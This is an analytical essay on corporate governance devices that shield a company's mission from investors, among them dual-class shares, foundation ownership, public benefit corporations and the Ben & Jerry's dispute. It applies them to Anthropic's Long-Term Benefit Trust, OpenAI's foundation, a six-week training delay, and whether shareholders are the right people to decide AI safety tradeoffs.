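These results suggest that investors value a founder's control while the founder's ideas are new and much of the founder's wealth is still in the company. They also support expiry clauses, or sunsets, that turn insiders' shares into ordinary ones after a set time. Most existing clauses are weak because they take effect only if the founder leaves or sells. Large investors favour equal votes within seven years of listing, but in 2022 no clause in the S&P 1500, an index of US companies, met that standard, according to ISS Corporate Solutions' *Dual Class Share Structures*. Few companies give up dual-class shares voluntarily. About 18% of those that Cremers and colleagues studied did so within nine years.

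A sunset on a founder's extra votes protects investors from an ageing founder, but it also stops protecting any purpose the founder used those votes to defend. Someone who wanted a company to stay cautious for decades would have to choose between a founder nobody can remove and investors who may want something else.

### Why investors buy what they vote against

Investors who already own shares in dual-class companies overwhelmingly want equal votes. In the previous section's recount of Alphabet's ballot, about 96% of the votes from outside the founder class supported equal voting. Mutual funds also tend to give less support to directors of newly listed dual-class companies. Yet the public bought SpaceX's dual-class shares, and Lichtenberg notes that the structure is especially common among the companies most investors want to own.

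Investors who object to dual-class shares but still buy them aren't necessarily being inconsistent. An investor who refuses to buy gives up the possible profit and changes nothing, because someone else will buy the shares. Index funds can avoid a company only if their index leaves it out. The index company S&P barred new dual-class companies from its main US indices in 2017 and lifted the ban in 2023.

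Buying a non-voting share shows that the buyer expects the profit to outweigh the missing vote, but not that the buyer shares the founder's aims. The price of a vote is also a poor guide to investors' preferences. In a model that Adams and Ferreira describe, the price depends on what one more vote would let its buyer change, which is almost nothing at Alphabet, where two founders decide the result of every shareholder vote. The 1% difference between the prices Berkshire paid for Alphabet's voting and non-voting shares is therefore weak evidence of how much Berkshire cared about having a say.

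### Foundations that own companies

A foundation can hold a company's votes indefinitely, even after the founder dies or loses interest. Thomsen and Kavadis (2022) define an enterprise foundation, also called an industrial foundation, as an independent body that owns a company and has no owners itself. These foundations are common in Denmark, and they usually aim both to keep the company stable and to fund charitable work from its dividends.

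The best-known example is the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Its A shares carry ten times as many votes as the B shares that the public can buy, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation owns all the A shares through a holding company. The foundation holds about 28% of the capital but about 77% of the votes, so the other shareholders cannot outvote it. Its own rules forbid it to sell the A shares.

Research at Copenhagen Business School has been favourable to foundation ownership. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues' *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (2018) uses Danish data to show that foundation-owned companies change owners and managers less often than others, borrow less and score higher on an index of long-term behaviour that covers finance and investment. The school's *Industrial foundations live forever* (2015) reports that these companies live five times longer than others, do better in crises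 and consider employee training important. An earlier study of listed Danish companies, Thomsen and Rose's *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, found no sign that foundation-owned companies had lower returns than others, even though a foundation with most of the votes rules out a takeover.

The comparison of lifespans probably exaggerates what foundations achieve. Founders usually give a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, whereas the other group includes new businesses, which often fail early. Low debt and few changes of manager could also reflect the kind of family that sets up a foundation. The findings also call for care because nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, helped to pay for the project. *Corrigendum* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) disclosed this funding, which the original article had left out.

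Long-term owners can also intervene in how a company is run. Novo Nordisk's foundation had promised stability, but in October 2025, after the company had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly and its share price had fallen sharply, the foundation demanded a faster and wider renewal of the board than the board proposed. The chair and six other independent directors stepped down, and the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, became chair of the company's board in November. Outside shareholders could not have stopped this even if they had all voted against it.

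### What a public benefit corporation owes, and to whom

A company can also write a purpose into its charter without changing who holds the votes, as public benefit corporations do in Delaware, where many large US companies are registered. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. At least every two years, the company must report to shareholders on how well it has promoted that benefit.

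The law does not specify how much weight each interest should get. Courts treat a decision as proper if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not do something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board would probably meet this test whether it gave up a year's profit for its purpose or gave up nothing.

Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance the interests they are required to consider. Those shareholders must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. A pension fund can easily meet the lower threshold. The directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit, so a community that is harmed by a company's decision and owns no shares has to rely on an investor who is willing to sue.

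On 29 July 2026 a Delaware court ruled for the first time on what directors of a public benefit corporation owe shareholders when control of the company changes hands. The case involved MPower Financing, a lender to international students that was running short of cash in early 2025. Two funds that were already lenders and shareholders offered $20 million in return for the right to convert about $109 million of debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in 2021. Full conversion would raise the funds' stake from about 25% to 85%. Holders of more than half the stock asked for a shareholder vote, and the chief executive and the company's lawyers recommended one, but a committee of independent directors approved the deal without one.

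Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must generally seek the best price for shareholders. The court held that this duty does not apply to a public benefit corporation, because it would conflict with the duty to balance, and dismissed the case, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026). The law firm warns against reading too much into the ruling, since the shareholders conceded important points and a higher court could disagree.

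Still, the directors' choice prevailed in this case even though most of the shareholders wanted a say. The charter promised help for students, but nothing in the ruling suggests that this purpose influenced the result. A legal form that gives directors more room to protect a purpose also makes it easier for them to ignore investors for other reasons.

Shareholders keep the power to remove the purpose. Until 2020, a Delaware company needed a supermajority of its shareholders to become a public benefit corporation or to stop being one. Since then an ordinary majority has been enough, if the board proposes the change and the charter sets no higher bar. The legal form can protect a purpose from a bidder or a lawsuit, but not if the board and the holders of a majority of the votes agree to drop it.

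### Two votes of 99%

Making it easier for companies to change legal form also helped investors choose a company's purpose. In January 2021 shareholders of Veeva Systems, which sells software to drug companies, voted on becoming a public benefit corporation. About 99% of the votes cast were in favour, and Veeva became the first listed company to convert. Its new charter commits it to making the industries it serves more productive and to creating good jobs.

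Insiders at Veeva held shares with ten votes each, but those extra votes can't explain the result. Even if insiders had cast half of all the votes, about 98% of the other votes would still have been in favour. This is the clearest case here of investors choosing a mission themselves, knowing that directors could then put it ahead of investors' returns.

But the vote did not show how much profit investors would give up for the mission if the two conflicted. More productive customers and well-paid staff are good for a software company, so a shareholder who cared only about money had little reason to object to the mission. A 99% vote for an AI company's safety mission would be just as hard to interpret.

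In June 2020 shareholders of Danone, the French food company, voted by more than 99% to make it an *entreprise à mission*, a legal status that France had created the year before. The status commits a company to social and environmental goals and to a committee that monitors them. Emmanuel Faber, the chairman and chief executive, told the shareholders that they had toppled a statue of Milton Friedman, the economist who argued that a company's social responsibility is to increase its profits.

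Danone's sales then fell in the pandemic, and its shares did worse than its rivals'. In November Faber announced up to 2,000 job cuts. Two investment firms, Bluebell Capital and Artisan Partners, pressed for new leadership. On 14 March 2021, less than nine months after the mission vote, the board removed Faber from both positions.

Danone kept its legal commitment to the mission, and its critics said they objected to its results and to the concentration of power in one person, so the case does not show that investors had rejected the mission. They had never had to choose between the mission and a loss of a stated size. When losses came, the board had to decide whether Faber, the mission's main advocate, should stay. Shareholders still elected the board under the new status, and Faber lost his job because investors were impatient.

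Danone's shareholders could have voted on how much the mission should cost them. A fund that owns Novo Nordisk's public shares has no effective vote on that question, because the foundation can outvote everyone else. This control makes the foundation better at protecting a purpose from impatient investors, but it also means that the foundation's votes cannot show what those investors want.

### Ben & Jerry's and its owners

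Ben & Jerry's tried to protect its purpose by contract. Unilever, the British consumer goods company, bought the Vermont ice cream maker in 2000 against competition from rival bidders. Unilever told its chief lawyer to design a governance structure that would make its offer stand out, according to a court brief from the brand's charity, the Ben & Jerry's Foundation (2026). Under the agreement, Ben & Jerry's kept its own board, which had a majority of independent directors and primary responsibility for the social mission.

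Unilever owned Ben & Jerry's, but the agreement limited its control of the board. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked for it in writing, according to another Ben & Jerry's Foundation filing. If Unilever broke the deal, two directors could sue it at Unilever's expense, according to Food Online (2000).

The arrangement came under strain in 2021, after Ben & Jerry's chose to end its sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever licensed the brand there without the independent board's approval, and the two sides settled in 2022. In November 2024 the board sued, accusing Unilever of blocking its public statements about Gaza and other subjects. It later alleged that Unilever had forced out a chief executive who supported the brand's activism. BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026)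 sets out the allegations. Unilever denies censoring the brand and says the chief executive resigned voluntarily.

In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business, which owns Ben & Jerry's, as the Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept a stake of just under 20%. In December new rules for Ben & Jerry's directors took effect. They included a nine-year term limit that counted years already served, which ended the terms of three directors, among them the chair, Anuradha Mittal. By late January 2026 six of the eight board members had gone, and the remaining two had links to Magnum or Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). Magnum says the changes follow the merger agreement and standard practice across its business, according to VermontBiz's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*.

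On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims, and part of an eighth, in Ben & Jerry's lawsuit against Unilever. He wrote that the independent board's powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's", and noted a tension between the authority the agreement gave the board and the limits it put on the directors' power to sue, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026). The former directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and can pursue missed payments on their own behalf, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

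The court ruled that the people accusing Unilever of censoring the brand had no right to bring most of the case, and it did not decide whether the accusation was true. A promise to protect a company's purpose gives little protection if the people guarding it cannot go to court, and the guarantee reported in 2000 turned out to be much narrower than it had sounded.

Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace its charitable foundation. The new directors have experience in civil rights, environmental justice and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). Co-founder Ben Cohen argues that the company appointed them improperly and that the changes undermine the independence of the social mission. A company spokesperson said the appointments follow the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman,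 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). Mittal is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation, and in September Magnum accused the former chair of fostering a toxic culture (Claims Journal, 2026, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*).

The owner has prevailed so far, although the agreement lasted more than 20 years before Ben & Jerry's board lost its independent majority. BakeryandSnacks, citing Reuters, reported that a group of Magnum's shareholders had asked how the company would preserve the board's independence, because they thought the conflict could damage the brand's value. These shareholders can vote on Magnum's directors but not on Ben & Jerry's board, because Ben & Jerry's is a subsidiary.

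## Founder shares, trusts and foundations at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI protect their purposes through the ownership of the company, whereas Ben & Jerry's had only a contract, and its owner controlled everything else. Anthropic splits control between its seven founders and a group of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, while a non-profit foundation controls OpenAI. Outside investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into the two companies but cannot choose most of either board.

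### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 with five classes of stock, two of which have only one share each. The table below combines information from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, and Zinner's account of the final prospectus. The "general vote" covers shareholder proposals, most other matters put to shareholders, and the election of the three directors the Trust does not choose.

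| Class | Holder | Claim on profit | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Yes | One per share, but only 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
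| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the founders' and trustees' special powers should not be added together, because they apply to different votes. The founders can win any general vote but cannot pick the Trust's directors. The trustees pick most of the board but have no say on a shareholder proposal.

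Class N stock generally converts to Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon and Google sold their combined 28% of the company, the buyers would get votes. But they would share the same 49.9% of votes with all other Class A holders, so the sale would dilute the public's votes without reducing the founders' majority. Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund also holds 846.8 million Class N shares, roughly 5% of the company, according to Lichtenberg.

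Class E stock pays nothing, and Popular AI describes its votes as covering specified protections. The stock could matter a great deal if someone tried to overrule the Trust.

### A majority that needs almost no shares

A founder whose shares carry the ordinary ten votes each loses control once their stake falls below about 9.1% of the company. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic's founders can each give away 98% of their stock and still keep a say over the 50.1% voting majority, which the company cannot dilute by issuing new shares.

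Each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares. The size of the Public Benefit Fund implies that the company has around 17 billion shares in all, so the founders together own roughly 10% of it. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which would leave the group with about 2%. If a safety measure then cost shareholders $10 billion, the founders would lose about $200 million, compared with about $1 billion today. Giving away the stock would therefore reduce their losses from putting safety first, but also their losses from a reckless release.

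The founders' Class A shares currently add to their control. Amazon, Google and the Public Benefit Fund hold about a third of the company in non-voting stock, so the founders own at least 15% of the Class A shares. Together with the Class F share, these give the founders about 57% of the general vote.

A majority of the founders who remain in the founders' company must agree on how to vote the Class F share. If they cannot, its votes are generally cast in the same proportions as those of the Class A stock. Suppose shareholders propose that Anthropic publish its conditions for releasing a model, and three founders support this, three oppose it and one abstains. If 60% of the Class A votes are against the proposal, 60% of the Class F votes are cast against it too, and it fails.

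While the Class F share exists, outside investors can therefore decide a general vote only if the founders are deadlocked. Much of the decision would then be up to the managers of large funds, and it is often hard to tell from their votes what their savers want.

The Class F share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, power becomes more concentrated as founders leave. With three left, any two who agreed could cast 50.1% of the vote.

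Large investors would consider this a weak sunset because it depends on founders leaving, and it would give them little power even after it took effect. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms. Shareholders could replace only about a third of the board in any year. Class A holders would control the general vote for the first time, but the Trust would still elect four of the seven directors because its share does not expire.

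### Who chooses the trustees

The Trust has five seats, and one was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported Stubbs's appointment five days before the company filed for its offering.

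Anthropic wants the trustees to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote and serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. They must notify the board's nominating and governance committee before appointing anyone. Daniela Amodei, a founder and the company's president, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires the committee to be independent but exempts companies whose board a single holder controls, and the Trust's majority qualifies Anthropic for the exemption. As a result, a rule meant to protect shareholders does not apply, and a manager whom the Trust is supposed to help supervise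 learns in advance who may join it. The notice requirement does not give the committee a veto, but Anthropic has also described the trustees as choosing their colleagues "in consultation with Anthropic".

The founders also helped choose the first trustees, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Frazier called the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

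The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They influence the company by advising it and by electing and removing directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, found that the charter in force before the listing also required Anthropic to warn the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

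For part of 2026, the Trust did not have the board majority that its rights allow. Jay Kreps, one of the directors it had elected, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties, so he would have decided if the board had split along those lines over a release. Anthropic's wording gives the Trust a majority of the "authorized" seats, but the trustees must fill those seats to have a majority of the votes.

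### Who can overrule the trustees

The Trust's original design let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change it without the trustees' consent. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by people who worked on the design, defends this as a safeguard for stockholders in what it calls a modest experiment. The required supermajority grows over time so that the company's commitment becomes firmer as its technology becomes more powerful.

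Critics thought that this safeguard might defeat the Trust's purpose. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust. It also objected that Anthropic had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell whether the Trust could act against stockholders' wishes.

The charter in force before the listing contained no way to remove the Trust against its will, according to loops. Converting the Trust's share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of stock. Any power to remove the Trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in early October.

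After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. This is compatible with Stokel-Walker's account that any change to the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties, because those parties need not include the trustees.

If Mowshowitz is right, the people who can overrule the Trust are the managers it is meant to restrain and the staff who work for them. The founders cannot act without the employees, and staff who joined for the mission might refuse to weaken the Trust. But many also own stock, so they would lose money on any safety tradeoff that costs shareholders money. Outside holders of Class A stock could not remove the Trust without the founders, and might not be able to stop the founders from overruling it.

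Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Trust's share. KSL reports that even if the share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. But the law lets the directors of a public benefit corporation decide how much weight to give the company's purpose, so those provisions would protect the mission much less than a board majority would.

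### The six-week delay, traced through the structure

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, chief executive Dario Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the company's next model. Amodei, who was responsible for the decision, is also a director and one of the seven founders who control the general vote, so nobody needed to ask the other shareholders.

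It is less clear whether management needed anyone else's agreement. Stokel-Walker could not establish from the prospectus who has the final say on releasing a powerful and possibly dangerous model, and Frazier had seen no explicit mandate for leaving such decisions to the board. Who decides when to start training is probably no better defined. The board has a safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust elected Narasimhan, and loops infers that it elected Liddell too. The committee was the obvious place to review the delay, but Frazier's reading suggests that its approval was not formally required.

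The structure would matter more if management wanted to start training and the trustees wanted to wait. The trustees cannot order a delay. They would have to persuade the four directors they elect, or replace them. Those directors would then have to outvote the other three and instruct or dismiss the chief executive. If the dispute were about a six-week delay, the six weeks could easily pass before this process ended.

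In July 2026 the essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* asked who could delay the next training run. It considered the company's own safety policy, its customers, its computing partners, the public shareholders and the Trust, and argued that all but the Trust had either used up their power to do so or never had it. Four months later management did delay, without any visible push from the Trust. This shows that a willing management can delay, but leaves open whether anyone could stop an unwilling one.

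Investors had received mixed signals about how willing management was to slow down for safety. Mowshowitz took the October filing to mean that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would not slow AI development on its own, and that any further steps had to apply to the whole industry. He thought the filing understated both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The prospectus then disclosed a training delay of more than a month, and Amodei's announcement made it at least six weeks. Anthropic could answer that it was securing one model and not trying to set the industry's pace. An investor who had relied on the October filing might still have been surprised.

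Zinner's figures give a rough upper limit on the direct cost. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments falls due in the twelve months after 30 September, or about $8 billion in an average six weeks. If everything those payments cover had stood idle for six weeks, the waste would have been about 0.5% of the company's market value of roughly $1.5 trillion. The true figure must be much lower, because Anthropic kept serving its customers. Any lead it lost to rivals could cost more, but that loss can't be estimated from contracts.

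The share price is only weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Shares sold at $83 in the offering closed at $88.91 on 20 November, after the prospectus had disclosed the delay. They rose 7% on 30 November, but that rise coincided with too much other news to be treated as a response to the delay. At most, the prices suggest that the delay did not deter buyers.

### Sam Altman's dismissal and return

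OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is the best-known case of investors and staff overriding a board they had no right to elect. A non-profit controlled the business, and its directors answered to no shareholders. On 17 November they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). Other investors also pressed for Altman's return. He returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

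Fortune describes the dismissal as reportedly due in part to safety concerns, but an independent review found that the reason was a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety. The review is the more direct evidence, so the episode is a poor example of investors defeating a safety measure. It shows more clearly that a board's legal power has little effect if the staff can leave together for a rival that is ready to hire them.

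The employees' revolt showed how strongly they felt, which an ordinary ballot does not, because signing a threat to resign is riskier than ticking a box. But the employees were choosing whether one man should keep his job, and many of them had a financial interest in the company's success. Investors pressed the board privately, and there was no rule for combining their views, so the outcome cannot show how many of them wanted Altman back or what risks they would accept to have him.

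Anthropic's trustees could face the same problem. The Trust's four directors would have the votes to dismiss Dario Amodei over a release, but employees could threaten to follow him, as OpenAI's did. If Mowshowitz is right about who can overrule the Trust, the founders and staff would not even need to resign, because they would have a formal vote, which the leaders and employees who won at OpenAI lacked. If the founders did walk out, though, they would lose their controlling share 90 days after fewer than three of them were left.

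### What OpenAI's foundation can do

In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of it. An earlier plan would have left the non-profit mainly handing out charitable grants, with little control over the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the new plan, and because they supervise charities, they could negotiate terms on behalf of the public. The customers and independent directors of Ben & Jerry's had no one to negotiate for them.

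Under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general, the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. The memorandum also lets the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, including one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Delaware's attorney general obtained a condition that, on safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.

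That condition excludes investors' preferences from decisions about safety tradeoffs. If shareholders unanimously asked the board to release a model early because delay was costing them money, their request would not be a proper reason to do so. Nor would a unanimous request to delay a release, unless the delay served the mission.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects the directors | The Trust elects four of seven, and the general vote elects three | The Foundation appoints all of them |
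| That body's financial stake | None | 26% |
| Who normally decides on a release | Not clear from the prospectus | The chief executive or a delegate |
| Explicit power to halt a release | None for the Trust | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee |

OpenAI's rules are clearer than Anthropic's on who can stop a release, but they may still be hard to use. An internal group at OpenAI assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, but Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough. To stop a release, the committee has to overrule a decision the company has already made.

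The Foundation's independence is also open to question. Many of its directors sit on the company's board, and with its 26% stake it bears about a quarter of whatever a delay costs shareholders. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that with such overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She added that outsiders can hardly judge how well the company is governed because it does not have to publish much.

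OpenAI has taken some steps to reduce the overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. The Foundation therefore has the kind of specialist that Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's Trust now lacks.

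### Contracts that speak for large investors

Large investors can bargain for influence that ordinary shareholders don't get. Before the listing, holders of Anthropic's voting preferred stock, the kind venture capital funds usually buy, elected their own director, Yasmin Razavi. If the company issued certain kinds of stock without this director's approval, terms protecting existing investors from dilution took effect.

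An earlier Anthropic charter went further, loops reports, by requiring the approval of either the investors' director or 61% of the board for certain decisions. The Trust's four directors make up 57% of a board of seven, and three directors would make up 60% of a board of five, so the threshold is just high enough to stop a bare majority on either board from making those decisions alone. Anthropic kept the agreement listing the decisions private, so outsiders could not know whether they included a delay in training or release.

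Suppliers' contracts can affect safety decisions more directly, because some of the money depends on speed. Five of the seven technology companies that bought stock alongside the public offering sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners, so they earn more if Anthropic grows faster.

The November sale slightly weakened this pressure. Google bought about $10 billion of new shares, which cut the conditional financing that Anthropic could still request from it from $20 billion to $10 billion. AMD bought $2.5 billion of stock, half of what it had promised to buy under a deal linked to milestones. Anthropic therefore received about $12.5 billion in cash without waiting for those conditions to be met, and it can't lose that money by slowing down.

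Contracts have some strengths as a way to find out what investors want. Both sides have to state what a delivery date or a sales target is worth, and each gives something up for what it asks. A saver who picks a fund's voting policy does neither. But a supplier's terms reflect its interest in selling chips as well as its interest as a shareholder, and other investors can't see all the terms or outvote them. Contracts also have no rule for combining investors' preferences. Google's conditions apply because Google negotiated them, whatever the holders of the other 87% of the stock would prefer.

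### Whether buying the shares is consent

Anthropic warned buyers of its stock that they would have no control. Nobody had to buy, and an investor who wanted a vote could have bought shares in Microsoft, which has no founder share class. On this view, the offering itself served as the consultation, because people who disliked being governed by founders and trustees stayed away and the rest accepted the terms by buying.

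The earlier shareholders had a more explicit choice. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked them to approve the founders' special share, which would not exist if they had refused. But they also had a financial reason to approve it, because the listing would let them sell stock that had been hard to sell. Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company at the time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, so his own stake could not have secured the control that the other holders were giving up.

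This is a good argument against a buyer who later complains about having no vote, but much weaker evidence that investors support the company's approach to safety. Many of them never saw the terms, since an index fund buys Anthropic automatically once the company joins its index. The documents also did not make clear who decides on a release, so even a careful reader could not have consented to that arrangement. The October filing suggested that the company would not slow down alone.

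A price also combines too many things to reveal a preference about any one of them. Suppose two invented investors, Ana and Ben, can buy shares at the offer price of $83. Ana thinks a share is worth $100 if Anthropic moves as fast as it can and $90 if it is cautious. Ben thinks it is worth $85 if Anthropic moves fast and $95 if it is cautious, because he fears that an accident would ruin the company. Both buy whichever policy they expect, since all four values are above $83. Ana would vote against the delay and Ben for it, but their purchases look identical.

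Selling shares is a clearer signal if the seller announces the reason. Fortune reports that seven US states sold pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion in the dispute over Ben & Jerry's and Unilever, and their reason was clear. Few private investors explain their sales, and the shares they sell in protest go to buyers who object less.

The investors who care most about a safety tradeoff may never buy shares. Carla thinks an Anthropic share is worth $60 if the company races and $80 if it is cautious. Caution is worth $20 a share to her and $10 to Ben, but the share price is $83, so she does not buy and will not be included in a count of shareholders.

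## Whether investors are the right people to ask

Carla didn't buy Anthropic's shares because she wanted a more cautious company, so she has no vote on how cautious it should be. Many other people have no vote because they have no money to invest, yet an AI accident could hurt them as badly as any shareholder. Four groups have some claim to decide how much risk an AI company takes: its investors, the professionals who manage their money, founders or trustees whom investors can't remove, and governments.

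### Investors and their consciences

Hart and Zingales would let investors decide. The standard argument for giving shareholders the vote is that they have little other protection. Workers, customers and lenders have contracts with a company, and workers and customers can usually leave it, but shareholders can only sell, perhaps at a price that bad management has already lowered. Hart and Zingales add that the vote should cover everything shareholders care about, including harm to other people.

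They also deny that maximising profit is neutral. A board that gives up profit to cut the company's plastic waste hurts shareholders who care only about money, while a board that keeps the profit hurts those who mind the waste. The managers were not chosen for their moral judgement. Guidelines from the American Law Institute, a legal reform body, allow a chief executive to weigh ethical considerations but do not require it, even if every shareholder wants the chief executive to do so.

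The trouble with this position is that a small minority owns most of the shares. In their earlier article, Hart and Zingales describe a company's ultimate shareholders as "ordinary people", and many are. Gallup found in April 2026 that 58% of US adults own some stock, directly or through funds and retirement accounts, according to The Motley Fool. But most own very little. The Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* shows that households between the 50th and 90th percentiles of wealth held 11.6% of the total in early 2026. The Federal Reserve puts the poorer half's share at 1.1%, which leaves about 87% for the richest tenth. The richest 1% own more than half, according to International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026). An average household in that 1% therefore owns over 2,000 times as much stock as an average household in the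 poorer half.

These figures may overstate the concentration. *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5* (Liverance, 2026) puts the richest tenth's share at 88%, counting only stocks held outside retirement accounts. Workplace pensions spread ownership more widely, but a manager or the plan's sponsor normally casts those votes. Only 19.0% of families owned individual stocks directly in 2025, with a typical holding of $30,000 (Beren, 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly*).

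Suppose every household could vote its own stock on a safety measure, and the measure had the support of 40% of the richest tenth of households and 90% of the rest. Overall, 85% of households would back it, but it would lose because they would own only about 46% of the stock.

Hart and Zingales could answer that companies should change how they count votes. But their two arguments for the vote support different rules. If shareholders deserve a vote because they bear the company's losses, someone with a hundred times as much stock should have a hundred times as many votes. If they deserve it because they have consciences, each should have one vote, since there is no reason to count a rich person's conscience more than a poor person's. A company could use both rules, counting by money on financial questions and by person on moral ones, but whether to delay training an AI model is both a financial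 and a moral question.

The household figures also leave out owners who are not US households, including states that invest through funds such as Singapore's Temasek and Norway's oil fund. Citizens can at least question their own state's fund, though most countries have no such fund. Other owners are Anthropic's suppliers, including Amazon and Google. If Google could vote its stake, its managers would decide how, and its parent company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control most of the votes that elect the parent's board. Google's vote would therefore be a poor guide to the consciences of ordinary people.

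### Managers who have to ask first

Most investors will never study an AI company's safety measures, and Fisch and Schwartz (2024), in *Corporate Democracy and the Intermediary Voting Dilemma*, do not think they should have to. Savers who had to cast their own votes would mostly abstain or vote without much thought. Fisch and Schwartz also point out that executives took little notice of shareholders when millions of scattered individuals held the votes, and became responsive only after large institutions gathered those votes.

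Fisch and Schwartz still reject the current arrangement, in which managers vote on public questions without finding out what their savers think. On a subject such as climate change, they write, fund managers "lack the legitimacy to make such choices on their own." They propose "informed intermediation", in which a manager would have to ask savers for their views, consider these in votes and in private talks with companies, and report publicly on how it had done so. The manager would keep the final decision, because savers' answers may be vague or contradictory and somebody has to turn them into a vote at a particular company. Fisch and Schwartz argue that a manager's duty to act in savers' interests already requires it to ask, and they want regulators to make the requirement explicit.

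In the late 1970s the SEC invited comments on whether funds should poll their investors or pass votes through to them. Nearly everyone who responded was opposed, saying it would be technically difficult and savers would not be interested. Technology has since removed the technical difficulty. Lack of interest still seems to be a problem, judging by the 2% of eligible savers who use Vanguard's programme, although answering a short survey takes less effort than choosing a voting policy.

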